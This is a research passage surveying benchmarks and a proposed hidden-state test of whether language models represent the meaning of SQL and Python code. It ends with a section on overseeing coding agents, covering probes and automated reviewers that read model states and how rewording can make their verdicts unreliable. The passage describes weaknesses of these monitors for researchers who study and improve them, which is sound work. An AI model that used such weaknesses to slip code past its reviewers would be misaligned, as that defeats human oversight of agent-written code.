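Newer studies of SQL pairs count a verdict only if it comes with a machine-checked proof or counterexample. In Logos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first predicts whether two queries are equivalent and then has up to four hours to prove its answer. Ke and colleagues report that 95 percent of the 53,565 draft proofs the model sent to the checker did not compile. Logos settled 87 percent of the pairs, some without needing a proof from the model. For the other settled pairs, the model had the checker's feedback throughout, so the 87 percent figure shows little about what its hidden states represented after one reading.

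*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean in a similar way. A fixed search for proofs and counterexamples runs first, and a language model then gets at most five attempts at each pair left open. The model refuted 7 of the 25 remaining inequivalent pairs, but proved only 3 of the 292 equivalent ones. Counterexamples are easier to produce than proofs, so the difference need not mean that the model recognised inequivalence more easily. Logos settled 227 of 236 pairs from Calcite, which is also the source of SeQLean's pairs. Such success rates depend on the time limit, the library of ready-made lemmas and the proof language as well as the model.

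Rewriting a query also implies that the new version is equivalent. In *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, Narasayya and Chaudhuri found that roughly a third of the rewrites changed the results, which is the figure given in *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*. They used real queries on private company databases, which are likely harder than textbook pairs.

### Up to five changes at once

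For Python, there are direct tests of verdicts. SeqCoBench, the benchmark from *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, makes a single change to a program and asks whether the result is equivalent to the original. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, adapted nine of its changes and applied up to five of them in a row. Four of the nine alter what a program does:

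- swapping + with − and * with /
- turning the first True into False (or the first False into True, if there is no True)
- swapping "and" with "or"
- reversing comparisons, such as < and >

The other five are meant to preserve behaviour. They rename a variable, add an unused assignment, add a block that never runs, turn a > b into b < a, or rewrite a for loop as a while loop.

Saghatchian and colleagues started from 418 short Python exercises with unit tests and produced 67,658 pairs. An inequivalent pair contains exactly one altering change, and a failed test confirms that the behaviour differs. The label "equivalent" is less certain, because it rests on the design of the changes and on tests that still pass. The researchers then drew 4,500 pairs, with 450 equivalent and 450 inequivalent ones for each number of changes, and set three tasks:

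1. Say whether the two programs are equivalent.
2. For an inequivalent pair, pick the change responsible from a list of all nine.
3. List all the changes in the order in which they were made.

With a prompt that asked for written reasoning and included a worked example, five models from 2024 and 2025 got these percentages right:

| Model | Equivalence | Responsible change | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
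| Qwen3-235B | 99.69 | 93.47 | 26.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16 | 97.07 | 39.27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71 | 54.44 | 25.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93 | 22.67 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49 | 61.07 | 19.96 |

Mistral-Small correctly judged whether two programs were equivalent 94.71 percent of the time, but it identified the change that made their behaviour differ in only 54.44 percent of cases. Its success rate at identifying the change was 94 percent when there was one change and 41 percent when there were four. The model was least accurate on flipped True and False values, where it was right in 22 percent of cases.

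GPT-4.1-nano had the opposite bias to the early SQL models and called most pairs inequivalent. It recognised 99.33 percent of the inequivalent pairs but only 11.64 percent of the equivalent ones. Removing the worked example, whose answer was "no", raised its score on equivalent pairs to 31.16 percent. Yet it beat Mistral-Small at finding the change that made two programs differ, a task in which the prompt already states that they differ. Its low score on equivalent pairs therefore came partly from a bias toward answering "no".

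The scores for the full sequence are a poor measure of understanding. No model exceeded 1.11 percent with five changes, yet GPT-OSS identified single changes 99.22 percent of the time. At that accuracy, if its errors were independent, it would get all five right in about 96 percent of cases. The models probably fail on the order of the changes, which the code sometimes does not reveal. The change that adds a block that never runs also introduces a variable name derived from a hash, a scrambled number computed from the program as it stands at that moment. In one example, the same three changes produce the name cursor_scale in one order and token_depth in another. The prompt doesn't explain how to compute the hash, so a model that understood both programs perfectly would still have to guess the order.

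### What written reasoning adds

Saghatchian and colleagues also ran Qwen3-235B with prompts that demanded only the answer. Without a worked example, written reasoning raised its score for equivalence from 88.02 to 99.60 percent, and its score for finding the responsible change from 43.51 to 93.51 percent. The gain depends heavily on the number of changes:

| Changes | Equivalence, answer only | Equivalence, with reasoning | Responsible change, answer only | Responsible change, with reasoning |
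|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.33 | 100.00 | 93.78 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 91.78 | 99.56 | 52.44 | 92.67 |
| 3 | 88.11 | 99.56 | 29.11 | 92.22 |
| 4 | 82.56 | 99.56 | 24.00 | 91.33 |
| 5 | 79.33 | 99.33 | 18.22 | 91.33 |

A model that identified which changes were present and then named one at random would be right 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 percent of the time as the number of changes rose from one to five. Qwen's answer-only scores for naming the responsible change are close to these. Other kinds of error could produce similar scores, but the match suggests that Qwen could identify what had changed and could not determine, in one pass, which change mattered.

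This supports the view that the model works out much of the comparison while writing its response. When Qwen answers at once, the diagnosis has to come from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For about half of the pairs, Qwen needed to write something first to get the diagnosis right, which means the hidden state did not contain the diagnosis in a form the model could use.

The case is weaker for equivalence. Suppose Qwen can judge a share p of the pairs and answers at random on the rest, getting half of those right. Then p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.88, so p is 0.76. By this estimate, the model could judge 76 percent of all pairs before writing a word, and 59 percent of the pairs with five changes. Some of this may reflect wording, because every change that alters what the code does replaces an operator or a True or False, and the model could learn to react to such replacements.

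The model scored 93.78 percent on single changes, where the answer format and the numbered list were the same. The effect of written reasoning is therefore not mainly due to the model having trouble answering with only a digit or matching changes to their numbers in the list. Other explanations are still possible.

On pairs it can already judge, the model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it, but that can't explain a rise of 50 points.

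A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the extra computation might help whatever the words say, because every token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers. In that case, the comparison would still take place in the hidden states, only later. Researchers could test this by making the model write the same amount of irrelevant text, or by changing one step of its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match. The four prompts that Saghatchian and colleagues compared can't separate the effect of the extra computation from the effect of the words.

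Finally, the model's written reasoning may have little to do with meaning. The model is prompted to list the differences in the text and pick the one that explains the change in behaviour. The list describes each kind of change, so the model can rule out the renamed variable and the unused assignment without considering what the program computes. The gain would then come from keeping track of several differences at once. This would also fit the answer-only pattern, in which the model seems to notice the changes but not to sort them.

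Despite these results, the hidden states may still hold information about what each program means that the model can't use for a one-word answer. The comparison of prompts also covers only one model, with one response per pair.

### Right verdicts with wrong steps

If a model compares programs in writing, its written argument should be sound. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested this on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two invented languages. One language uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The other also inverts the conditions of "if" and "while", so a model that relies on Python's conventions will misread it.

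The five models were Opus-5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. When they reasoned freely, each judged at least 66 percent of the tasks correctly. Every pair is equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100 percent, and this figure doesn't measure whether the models can spot inequivalent programs.

The proofs are more informative. A proof consists of claims about matching pieces of the two programs. Each claim is that if relation P holds between their variables before the pieces run, relation Q holds afterwards. A checker tests whether the claims obey the rules of the language and fit together into an argument about the whole programs. Models may leave some claims as explicit assumptions, which they or a solver must then confirm.

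Without feedback, the checks accepted the weakest model's proofs on 36 percent of the tasks and the strongest model's on 94 percent. Feedback on failed steps raised the overall rate from 56.4 to 80 percent, and the two strongest models passed 97 percent. Qwen3.8-27B had the fewest accepted proofs, although it correctly predicted both programs' outputs on more than 90 percent of the pairs. Tracing one run of a program is evidently easier than stating what holds in every run.

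Accepted proofs also differ in how much the model proved and how much it assumed. On the 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna succeeded, Sol's assumptions covered 6.61 percent of the program statements and Luna's covered 76.62 percent. The models cannot fully check themselves either, since they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that a solver refuted.

One pair of programs shows how a model can reach the right verdict through a wrong step in its reasoning. Both programs compute one row of a picture of the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel, they start with x and y at 0, update them repeatedly until the values grow too large or a limit is reached, and add the number of updates to a total. The optimised version saves time by storing the squares of x and y. The original resets x and y at the end of a pixel if another one follows, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the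 next pixel.

Opus-5.5 correctly concluded that the programs are equivalent. But one step of its argument was that x and y are equal in both programs whenever they reach the top of the outer loop. Take a row of two pixels with a limit of three updates, where each update replaces x with x² + 1 for the first pixel and x² + 2 for the second, and y stays 0:

| At the top of the outer loop | x in the original | x in the optimised version |
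|---|---|---|
| Before the first pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Between the pixels | 0 | 5 |
| After the second pixel | 38 | 38 |

During the first pixel, x goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 5. The original then resets it, while x is still 5 in the optimised version. Opus's claim is false at that point because the two versions reset x at different times, which Opus describes in the next step of its argument. The totals still agree because the optimised version resets x before using it again.

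Wang and colleagues collected three free-form answers to this pair from Opus and three from Sol, and all six were correct. The Sol answer they quote contains no such false claim, but it leaves out how x and y are related between the pixels, which is a necessary step in the argument. So a written argument can improve a model's answers, as it did for Qwen, without reliably explaining why they are right. The verdict on the Mandelbrot pair may have come from recognising a familiar optimisation, from a correct idea that Opus expressed badly, or from a general tendency to say "equivalent".

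When Opus had to write a checkable proof that the same two programs were equivalent, it first assumed the relation between the outer loops without proving it. This assumption covered 80.33 percent of the statements in the two programs. When asked to prove the assumption, Opus replaced the false claim with three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last one. In one more round, Opus filled in the inner loops, and the proof passed without assumptions.

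## A test of representations built on equivalent queries

A model that judges two queries side by side can compare their texts without storing what either query returns. A test of hidden states can rule this out by giving the model one query at a time and comparing the states afterwards. Researchers have published nearly all the parts of such a test in work on English sentences, Python functions and robot programs, but nobody appears to have run the whole test on SQL. It has seven steps: choose queries, build triples, score distances, flip labels, hold out kinds of rewriting, train rival probes and swap states.

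### Choosing the queries

The first batch contains only conjunctive queries and unions of them, with at most three joins, on tables without NULLs or duplicate rows. An algorithm can label every pair of such queries as equivalent or not, so the researchers never have to discard a pair because a prover could not decide it.

Some of these queries should mix DISTINCT with ordinary counting. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* restates the rule that two conjunctive queries of this kind are equivalent exactly when there is a homomorphism in each direction that sends different counting variables to different counting variables. Without DISTINCT, J has four counting variables (two items and two prices) and K has two, so there is no such homomorphism from J to K. With DISTINCT in both, neither query has any counting variables, so the two ordinary homomorphisms found earlier are enough. The paper extends the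 rule to many schemas with keys by first merging patterns that a key forces to fit the same row. For example, J's two patterns are merged if cust is unique.

A second batch contains pairs of queries from real applications, with grouping, subqueries and LIMIT. Provers and refuters label these pairs, but the pairs they can label are not a random sample, so the researchers report how many remain unlabelled.

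### Triples that set wording against meaning

Each test item is a triple like A, B and C, with a query, an equivalent query that looks different, and an inequivalent one that looks similar. Researchers can measure how different two queries look by their *edit distance*, the fewest words they must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Ignoring brackets, this distance is 1 between A and C and 10 between A and B. Researchers can also count edits between syntax trees, which show how the parts of a query nest. Turning A into C changes one node of the tree, while turning A into B adds an inner SELECT. The test includes a triple only if B is further from A than C is on both measures.

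*VISLA Benchmark* (2024) made a similar check on image captions, using edit distance to confirm that captions with the same meaning looked less alike than captions with different meanings. For code, *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used CodeBLEU, a score that combines shared wording with shared structure. The paper set the threshold for counting two programs as similar by comparing it with human judgments of 100 program variants.

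The choice of B matters as much as its distance from A. In some triples, B should be the earlier equivalent query that uses NOT and OR, so that a state that encodes only the presence of OR can't pass. Some inequivalent queries should return different results from A only on unusual databases, to detect a model like the hypothetical answer model described earlier.

### The triple score

The model reads each query separately, followed by a semicolon, and the researchers record the semicolon's hidden state at every layer. For layer ℓ, the triple score is

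T(ℓ) = (number of triples in which A is closer to B than to C at layer ℓ) ÷ (number of triples)

Edit distance would score 0, because the researchers kept only triples in which C looks closer. Random vectors would score about 0.5. *ALEE* (2026) uses the same kind of score for sentences in different languages, under the name triplet accuracy.

A score between 0 and 0.5 is hard to interpret, because random noise in a state that otherwise holds only the wording would move the score from 0 towards 0.5. A score clearly above 0.5 needs another explanation, which could still be a few tidying rules. An untrained copy of the model gives a second baseline.

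*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the most similar published score, but for English sentences. It is computed on triples, each made up of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many words with the sentence but has a different meaning. A triple counts as a success only if the sentence and its paraphrase are the closest of the three possible pairs, so random distances would succeed a third of the time. Rizwan and colleagues scored every layer of several models and found that errors caused by shared words became rarer in later layers but never disappeared.

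Success also depended on what the distractor changed. Models trained to produce embeddings were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where distractors mostly swap one named thing for another. They did much worse on the collection from *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) when a distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation between objects. Replacing AND with OR changes how two conditions relate but keeps every name, so SQL triples probably resemble these harder cases.

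In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and paired each description with a correct function and up to four near-copies, each containing a single bug. Embedding models then ranked the functions by similarity to the description. The four leading models ranked at least one buggy version above the correct one for 67 to 78 percent of the descriptions. A random ordering of five versions would do so 80 percent of the time, so these models were only slightly better than chance at telling a working function from its near-copies. The best model still placed a working function among its first ten results every time, so it could match functions to the topic.

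Li and colleagues found something similar for pairs of programs. At a fixed similarity threshold, the embedding model BGE-M3 classified every equivalent program correctly, but its F1 score on look-alikes with different behaviour was 0.0025. A model can score low on look-alikes because it ranks them as more similar than equivalent programs, or because it ranks them correctly but gives both similarities above the threshold. The triple score uses no threshold, so it detects only the ranking error.

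### Flipping the label

J and K allow a more delicate test because adding DISTINCT to both makes them equivalent. The keyword ALL can stand in the same place as DISTINCT, but it keeps duplicates. SQL does this by default, so adding ALL doesn't change a query's meaning. J and K are inequivalent when both begin with SELECT ALL and equivalent when both begin with SELECT DISTINCT. If the hidden states track meaning, those for J and K should be closer together with DISTINCT than with ALL.

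They might also move closer for a dull reason, such as DISTINCT having a strong effect on every state that follows it. No pair can serve as a check by flipping the other way, because two queries that return the same rows with the same number of copies will still agree once the duplicates are gone. The check has to come from pairs whose label stays the same. For example, K and P, which returns only customers who ordered a pen, are inequivalent with either keyword. The researchers calculate:

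drop = distance with ALL − distance with DISTINCT

flip effect = average drop for pairs that become equivalent − average drop for pairs that don't

A positive flip effect means that the pairs moved closer by more than the keyword alone would explain.

A second version of the test changes the schema and keeps the queries the same. The researchers place the schema before each query because the model's representation of a token can draw only on what came earlier. One schema declares UNIQUE (cust, item), which leaves J and K inequivalent, and the other declares UNIQUE (cust), which makes them equivalent. The drop is the distance between J and K under the first schema minus the distance under the second. A model that ignored the schema when processing each query would show no flip effect, however well it represented the query's meaning under the usual rules.

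### Holding out families of rewrites

Measuring a distance involves no training, but researchers may also choose the best layer or fit a map that picks out the part of the state carrying meaning. Such choices can adapt to the particular rewrites in the data. To detect this, they sort the rewrites into families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Nesting | B for A |
| Negation | NOT (item <> 'pen' OR price <> 10) for item = 'pen' AND price = 10 |
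| Redundant join | J for K, both with DISTINCT |
| Subquery | IN for a join on a unique column |
| Splitting | UNION of two queries for one query with OR and DISTINCT |

They fit everything on four families and test on the fifth, repeating this until each family has been held out once. The baseline is a simple program that standardizes queries using rules for the four training families. It should score near zero on the fifth unless its rules also happen to cover that family.

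An ordinary split, in which training and test pairs come from the same source, would not reveal the problem. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, trained three sentence encoders on PAWS, a collection of paraphrases and similarly worded pairs that differ in meaning. On new PAWS pairs, the trained encoders reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93. AUC is the chance that a random paraphrase pair ranks above a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On question pairs from another collection, the same encoders scored 0.81 to 0.83 before the training and 0.69 to 0.74 after it. They had learned what counts as a paraphrase in PAWS but lost some of their more general ability to recognize paraphrases.

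Researchers should also report each family's score separately. Sun and colleagues found that embedding models with similar retrieval scores responded very differently to the same change, even though it preserved what the programs do. An average over families also depends on how often each occurs. Mahmud and colleagues address this for Python by drawing rewrites from a probability distribution they specify in advance, so readers know what an average covers.

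### Rival probes

The next step adapts Jin and Rinard's control, which retrained a probe on invented meanings for the robot's commands. SQL needs no invented meanings because it already has two natural readings, bag semantics and set semantics. Every pair of queries gets one label under each. The researchers train a bag probe and a set probe on the same hidden states, and each probe receives the element-by-element differences and products of the two queries' states.

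Comparing the two probes directly would be unfair, because one kind of equivalence may be easier to work out from the text. The researchers therefore test both probes twice, on queries that begin with SELECT ALL and on the same queries with SELECT DISTINCT. SQL follows the bag reading in the first case and the set reading in the second. They then calculate:

crossover = (bag score − set score, with ALL) − (bag score − set score, with DISTINCT)

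If the states only record the text, a probe can compute either label from the rest of the query without using the keyword, so the crossover should be about zero. If the model processes each query according to its meaning, the bag probe should have an advantage with ALL and lose it with DISTINCT. Differences in difficulty cancel out in the crossover. Only pairs whose labels disagree, like J and K, can produce a crossover, so the dataset needs many of them.

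### Swapping states

The last step tests whether the model uses what its states contain. The prompt gives a query, a semicolon, the four-row Orders table and a question about which customers the query returns. The researchers then:

1. block later tokens from attending to the query's words, so that information about the query can reach them only through the semicolon;
2. keep the prompts that the model still answers correctly;
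3. replace the semicolon's states in the run on A with those from the run on B, and check that the answer is still Ana;
4. replace them with those from the run on C, and check that the answer becomes Ana, Ben and Cleo.

An unchanged answer after the swap with B is weak evidence without the swap with C, because the answer would also stay the same if the model ignored the semicolon. Models do not normally have to get their information about a query from a single token, so few prompts may pass the second check. Adding the same short comment after every query would give the model more tokens in which to store that information.

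Both swaps could work because the states at the semicolon carry the query's text and later layers evaluate it. A stricter version swaps only the part of the state that the researchers fitted on other rewrite families. If that part encodes the query's meaning, replacing A's with C's should make the model name C's customers but still write A when asked to repeat the query.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) shows one way to find such a part. The researchers averaged a model's vectors for translations of a sentence into six languages, which kept the shared meaning and reduced the effect of wording. Removing this average from a sentence's vector made the sentence less similar to its paraphrases but barely affected its similarity to sentences with the same grammar. The separation was incomplete, because removing grammar in the same way also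 weakened the signal for meaning. The same method could be applied to SQL by averaging a model's vectors for many equivalent versions of a query.

Trying the swaps on the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained would take little work, since their collection already includes pairs of prompts that differ in one element. But those models write queries from English requests, so they would need further training to answer queries.

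### One round with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Suppose researchers test one middle layer of a model on 1,000 triples from three families. The triple scores, in percent, are:

| Family | Triples | Edit distance | Untrained copy | Trained model | Trained model, fitted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | 400 | 0 | 3 | 85 | 93 |
| Negation | 300 | 0 | 4 | 52 | 54 |
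| Redundant join | 300 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 31 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 63 |

For the last column, the researchers fitted a map on two families and tested it on the third.

The modest success suggested by the overall score of 58 percent comes entirely from nesting, where a state that only registers AND and OR would do well. With 300 triples, sampling error is between five and six percentage points either way, so the 52 percent on negation is indistinguishable from what random vectors would score. The model scores higher on redundant joins than its untrained copy does, but noise could account for the difference.

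The flip test gives the same result. Pairs like J and K have an average distance of 0.30 with ALL and 0.26 with DISTINCT, while the average for pairs whose label doesn't change falls from 0.41 to 0.37. Both drops are 0.04, so the flip effect is zero. Changing the schema has no effect either. The bag probe leads the set probe by 2 points with ALL and 1 point with DISTINCT, and this crossover of 1 point is within sampling error.

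Swapping in B's whole state leaves the answer correct in 91 percent of prompts, and swapping in C's whole state produces C's answer in 88 percent. Swapping in only the fitted part of C's state produces C's answer in 9 percent. The invented model most resembles the tidying model imagined earlier, because it removes some differences in wording and its later layers work from the text that remains. If the researchers had swapped only whole states, they might have concluded that the model represents meaning.

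### What each pattern would show

Other combinations of results would point to other explanations:

| Triple score | Flip effect and crossover | Swap of the fitted part | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 in every family | None | No effect | The state stores wording; the model may work out the meaning later |
| High in fitted families, low in held-out ones | None | No effect | The model tidies the text |
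| Above 50 percent in every family | None | Changes the answer | The state tracks which rows a query returns, but not how many copies |
| Near 0 in every family | Positive | Changes the answer | The state holds meaning in a small part, and wording dominates the distances |
| Above 50 percent in every family | Positive | No effect | The state holds meaning, but the model may not use it at this point |
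| Above 50 percent in every family | Positive | Changes the answer | The state tracks the meaning of these queries, and the model uses it |

Real results will rarely match a row exactly. For example, a model may show a flip effect for DISTINCT but not for the schema, which would suggest that it handles duplicates without applying constraints. A swap may also have no effect because the model is using a second copy of the information that the researchers did not replace.

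### Memorised rewrites

Database textbooks describe many of these rewrites, and a model may have learned from them that certain patterns go together. Models may also have seen existing benchmarks during training. *SPENCE* (2026) looked for signs of this in collections of English questions and SQL queries, and found the strongest signs for older collections such as Spider and weak signs for the newer BIRD. The test should therefore generate its own queries, with new table and column names. *GEqO* (2024) similarly trains its detector of equivalent SQL expressions in a form that doesn't depend on any one schema.

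New names prevent a model from recalling a specific pair, but it can still recall the general rule. Holding out a family keeps it out of the data used to fit the probe and the map, but the model may have read about that family many times. A harder test would change the rules of the language, as Wang and colleagues did when they inverted the conditions of "if" and "while". A prompt could state that in this dialect a plain SELECT removes duplicates. J and K would then be equivalent without DISTINCT, which they are not in standard SQL. If their states moved closer together, memory of standard SQL could not explain the change. If they didn't, the model might still represent standard SQL well but fail to apply an unusual instruction.

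### The choice of token and measure

Published results vary with how researchers reduce many hidden states to one vector. In Rizwan and colleagues' experiments, averaging over all tokens generally gave higher success rates than using the last token, and the difference was clearer on CounterFact than on the harder collection. Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging made paraphrases more similar and sentences with the same grammar less so, because it discards word order. Last-token vectors showed similar but weaker patterns.

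However, averaging also makes the representations of A and C more similar because the two queries begin with the same words. Using only the semicolon's representation avoids this, but a low score could then mean only that the model doesn't gather a query's meaning in one token. Researchers should report both versions and treat a result that appears in only one as uncertain.

Layout can also affect a model's vectors far more than content does. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the same logic problems in fifteen formats. Format explained 96.8 percent of the variation in the averaged last-layer states, and the problems' content explained the remaining 3.2 percent. The SQL test should therefore use the same spacing and capitalization throughout. Acevedo and colleagues compare vectors by ranking which other sentences are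 nearest, and these rankings don't change when all the vectors shift or stretch together. Their measure would be a useful check on cosine similarity.

With many layers, tokens and measures to choose from, some combination may score well by luck. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the combination on one set of queries and reporting its score on another. This may have little effect on the results. When Deng chose layers this way, the choice stayed the same for 26 of 30 models, and the scores changed by 0.001 on average.

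### Meaning that the model works out later

A low triple score may also mean that the model compares the meanings of two queries only when they appear in the same prompt. Deng's main experiment supports this possibility for English. Its paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs had about the same word overlap. When models read the two sentences separately, cosine similarity and simple probes reached AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.61. When models with at least 1.5 billion parameters from three families read both sentences in one prompt, a probe on the last token reached 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one lowered the AUC to about 0.5, so the probe was responding to the pairing.

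The separate states contained the information, but in a form that was hard to extract. A small network that could compare the two sentences token by token reached 0.68 to 0.87, but it needed 49,000 training pairs, about forty times as many as the probe on the joint prompt.

The SQL test should therefore have a second condition, in which the model reads A and B, or A and C, in one prompt, and a probe predicts whether the two queries are equivalent. If the probe succeeds here but fails when the model reads the queries separately, that would suggest that the model works out the relation only when it sees both. The model might still have compared the queries' texts rather than their answers. This condition needs held-out families and look-alikes just as much as the first.

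The model may make some comparisons only as it writes, as Qwen3-235B's results on Python programs suggested. Researchers could ask the model to explain each query before they record its state, then calculate the triple score again. If the score rises, they need to measure the edit distance between the explanations of A and B to check whether they use the same words, because wording would then be a good guide to meaning again.

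### Beyond the fragment

Success on short conjunctive queries would show that a model can represent the meaning of some code. It would be weak evidence that the model can do the same for queries with nested NOT EXISTS or several levels of grouping, where equivalence is harder to determine and no algorithm can decide every case. The second batch extends the test toward these harder queries, but its unknown pairs leave a gap in its coverage of the most difficult ones. If the triple score falls steadily as queries gain joins and subqueries, researchers can at least report where the representation begins to fail.

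Researchers could already build Python versions of the triples. Kapoor and Khan's buggy functions could serve as look-alikes, and Mahmud and colleagues' fourteen rewrites could produce equivalent programs that look different, if researchers apply enough of them to move a program further from the original than a single bug does. As with Saghatchian and colleagues' pairs, the label "equivalent" would be less certain than the label "not equivalent". Python also has no close counterpart to replacing ALL with DISTINCT. But for f and g, the earlier functions that add the numbers from 1 to n, a comment specifying whether n can be negative could take the place of the schema.

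Results from SQL do not necessarily predict those from Python in either direction. Training data probably contains far more Python than descriptions of query equivalence, so a model that fails on J and K might still recognise that f and g agree.

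## Why this matters for overseeing agents that write code

An *agent* is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. The people who approve its code have a practical reason to ask what models represent. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents write more code than people can read.
2. Overseers therefore rely on automated reviewers, some of which read a model's hidden states.
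3. Code with the same behaviour reaches these reviewers in many different wordings.
4. A reviewer that reads hidden states stays reliable across those wordings only if the states reflect what the code does.

If all four hold, overseers can't tell how far to trust such a reviewer until they know whether models represent meaning.

### How much code, and who reviews it

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports two figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second figure is better evidence that people can't keep up, because they could read a small amount of code whoever wrote it. Someone who spent ten minutes a day reading a colleague's code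 in 2024 would now need over seven and a half hours. Anthropic sells the model and probably uses it more than most companies do, so the first premise is well supported for one company and plausible for others.

The second premise is only partly established. Automated review is in use, but the published tools that review code by reading a model's hidden states are research prototypes. They also need access to the model's weights, so for now they are an option for model developers and users of open models, but not for companies that rent a model over the internet.

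### The same behaviour in different words

Wording varies for harmless reasons, such as programmers renaming variables, formatting tools rearranging lines, or two models solving the same task in different styles. Mahmud and colleagues tested whether agents cope with such variation. For 54 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real Python project, they produced variants of each project with their 14 kinds of rewrite. Each variant combined three randomly chosen kinds, and the rewrites always covered the files that needed fixing. They targeted about 7 percent of the lines in a typical variant. The researchers kept a variant only if the task's tests gave the same results on it as on the original.

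The study paired each of four models with each of two *scaffolds*, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. Every pair attempted every task 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six of these falls were statistically significant, and the largest was 6.7 percentage points. Costs rose more consistently, by up to 23 percent. No model was robust in every combination. On the same benchmark, for example, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate fell by 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.2 with the other.

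These losses are modest, and some of them have little to do with meaning. Two of the 14 rewrites plant decoys, such as an unused piece of text that contains a word from the problem report. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the project for such a word and several decoys misled it. A text search returns decoys however well the model understands the code. In a more telling run, a difference in wording led Kimi K2.5 to a false conclusion about behaviour. A rewrite had split a log message into two pieces, and when a unit test failed on that code, the model blamed the split instead of its own faulty edit and submitted the wrong patch.

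For a reviewer, the effect of rewording is easy to measure. Suppose that the reviewer calls each program "correct" or "faulty" for a given request. Two equivalent programs are either both correct or both faulty, so if the verdict flips between them, it is wrong about exactly one. If the verdict flips on a fraction f of equivalent pairs, then

average error rate on those programs ≥ f / 2.

If a reviewer gives different verdicts on the two programs in 10 percent of equivalent pairs, at least 5 percent of its verdicts are wrong, because one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong. An overseer can calculate this minimum without knowing which programs are correct, as long as someone has proved the pairs equivalent.

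The formula also shows a flaw in the fourth premise. A reviewer that relies on wording can have a low f if the rewrites don't change the cues it uses, as the imaginary tidying model would on the rewrites its rules cover. So the premise is true of rewriting in general but not of any fixed list of rewrites. A low f also isn't enough to make a reviewer reliable, because a reviewer that calls everything correct never flips its verdict.

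### Predicting correctness before any code exists

The earliest time to give a warning is before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt before the model wrote a solution. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 178 problems.

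A linear probe predicted from the hidden state which attempts would pass, with an AUC of 0.881, where guessing would give 0.5. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe might have relied partly on length. To remove that cue, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.842.

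The state therefore holds more than the prompt's length. But no code exists at that point, so the probe can't be reading what the code does. The obvious alternative is that it reads the problem's difficulty, which ranged from easy to hard and which Di Cicco did not control for. To use invented figures, if there were 148 problems at each of three levels and the model solved 126 easy ones, 44 medium ones and 8 hard ones, matching the real total of 178 solved, a probe that recognised only the level would have an AUC of 0.87.

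A warning of this kind can still be useful. Of the 266 problems that the model failed at first, it solved only 20 within five attempts, so an overseer would benefit from sending such problems elsewhere early. But the probe's score isn't evidence for or against the fourth premise, because it is computed before the code is written. Neither rewriting the finished code nor replacing query A with query C, which does something different, can change the score.

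### Finding a direction for correctness

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied probes that do read the code. The best of their methods takes the average hidden state of a set of correct programs and subtracts the average for a set of faulty ones:

v = average h(correct) − average h(faulty)

A new program's score is how far its own hidden state points along v:

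s(P) = h(P) · v / |v|

They tried this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The test was to pick the correct program out of four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

The results depended heavily on the details of the method. With one version of the prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71 to 77 percent on the BigCodeBench benchmark, while using the last token gave 48 to 54 percent. On another benchmark, HumanEval, the order was reversed, with 50 to 64 percent for the average and 65 to 75 percent for the last token. An overseer who chose a version by testing it on one kind of code could lose 20 points on another.

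Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that irrelevant differences were blurring the direction. One of their examples asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The faulty program steps through the odd positions in a loop, while the correct one is a single expression, so the two differ in style as well as in the mistake. The researchers therefore built pairs that differ only in a fault. They made one small edit to a correct program, such as changing + to −, and kept the result if it failed the tests. They also had another model rewrite the faulty programs, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct choices among four candidates, averaged over models and prompts:

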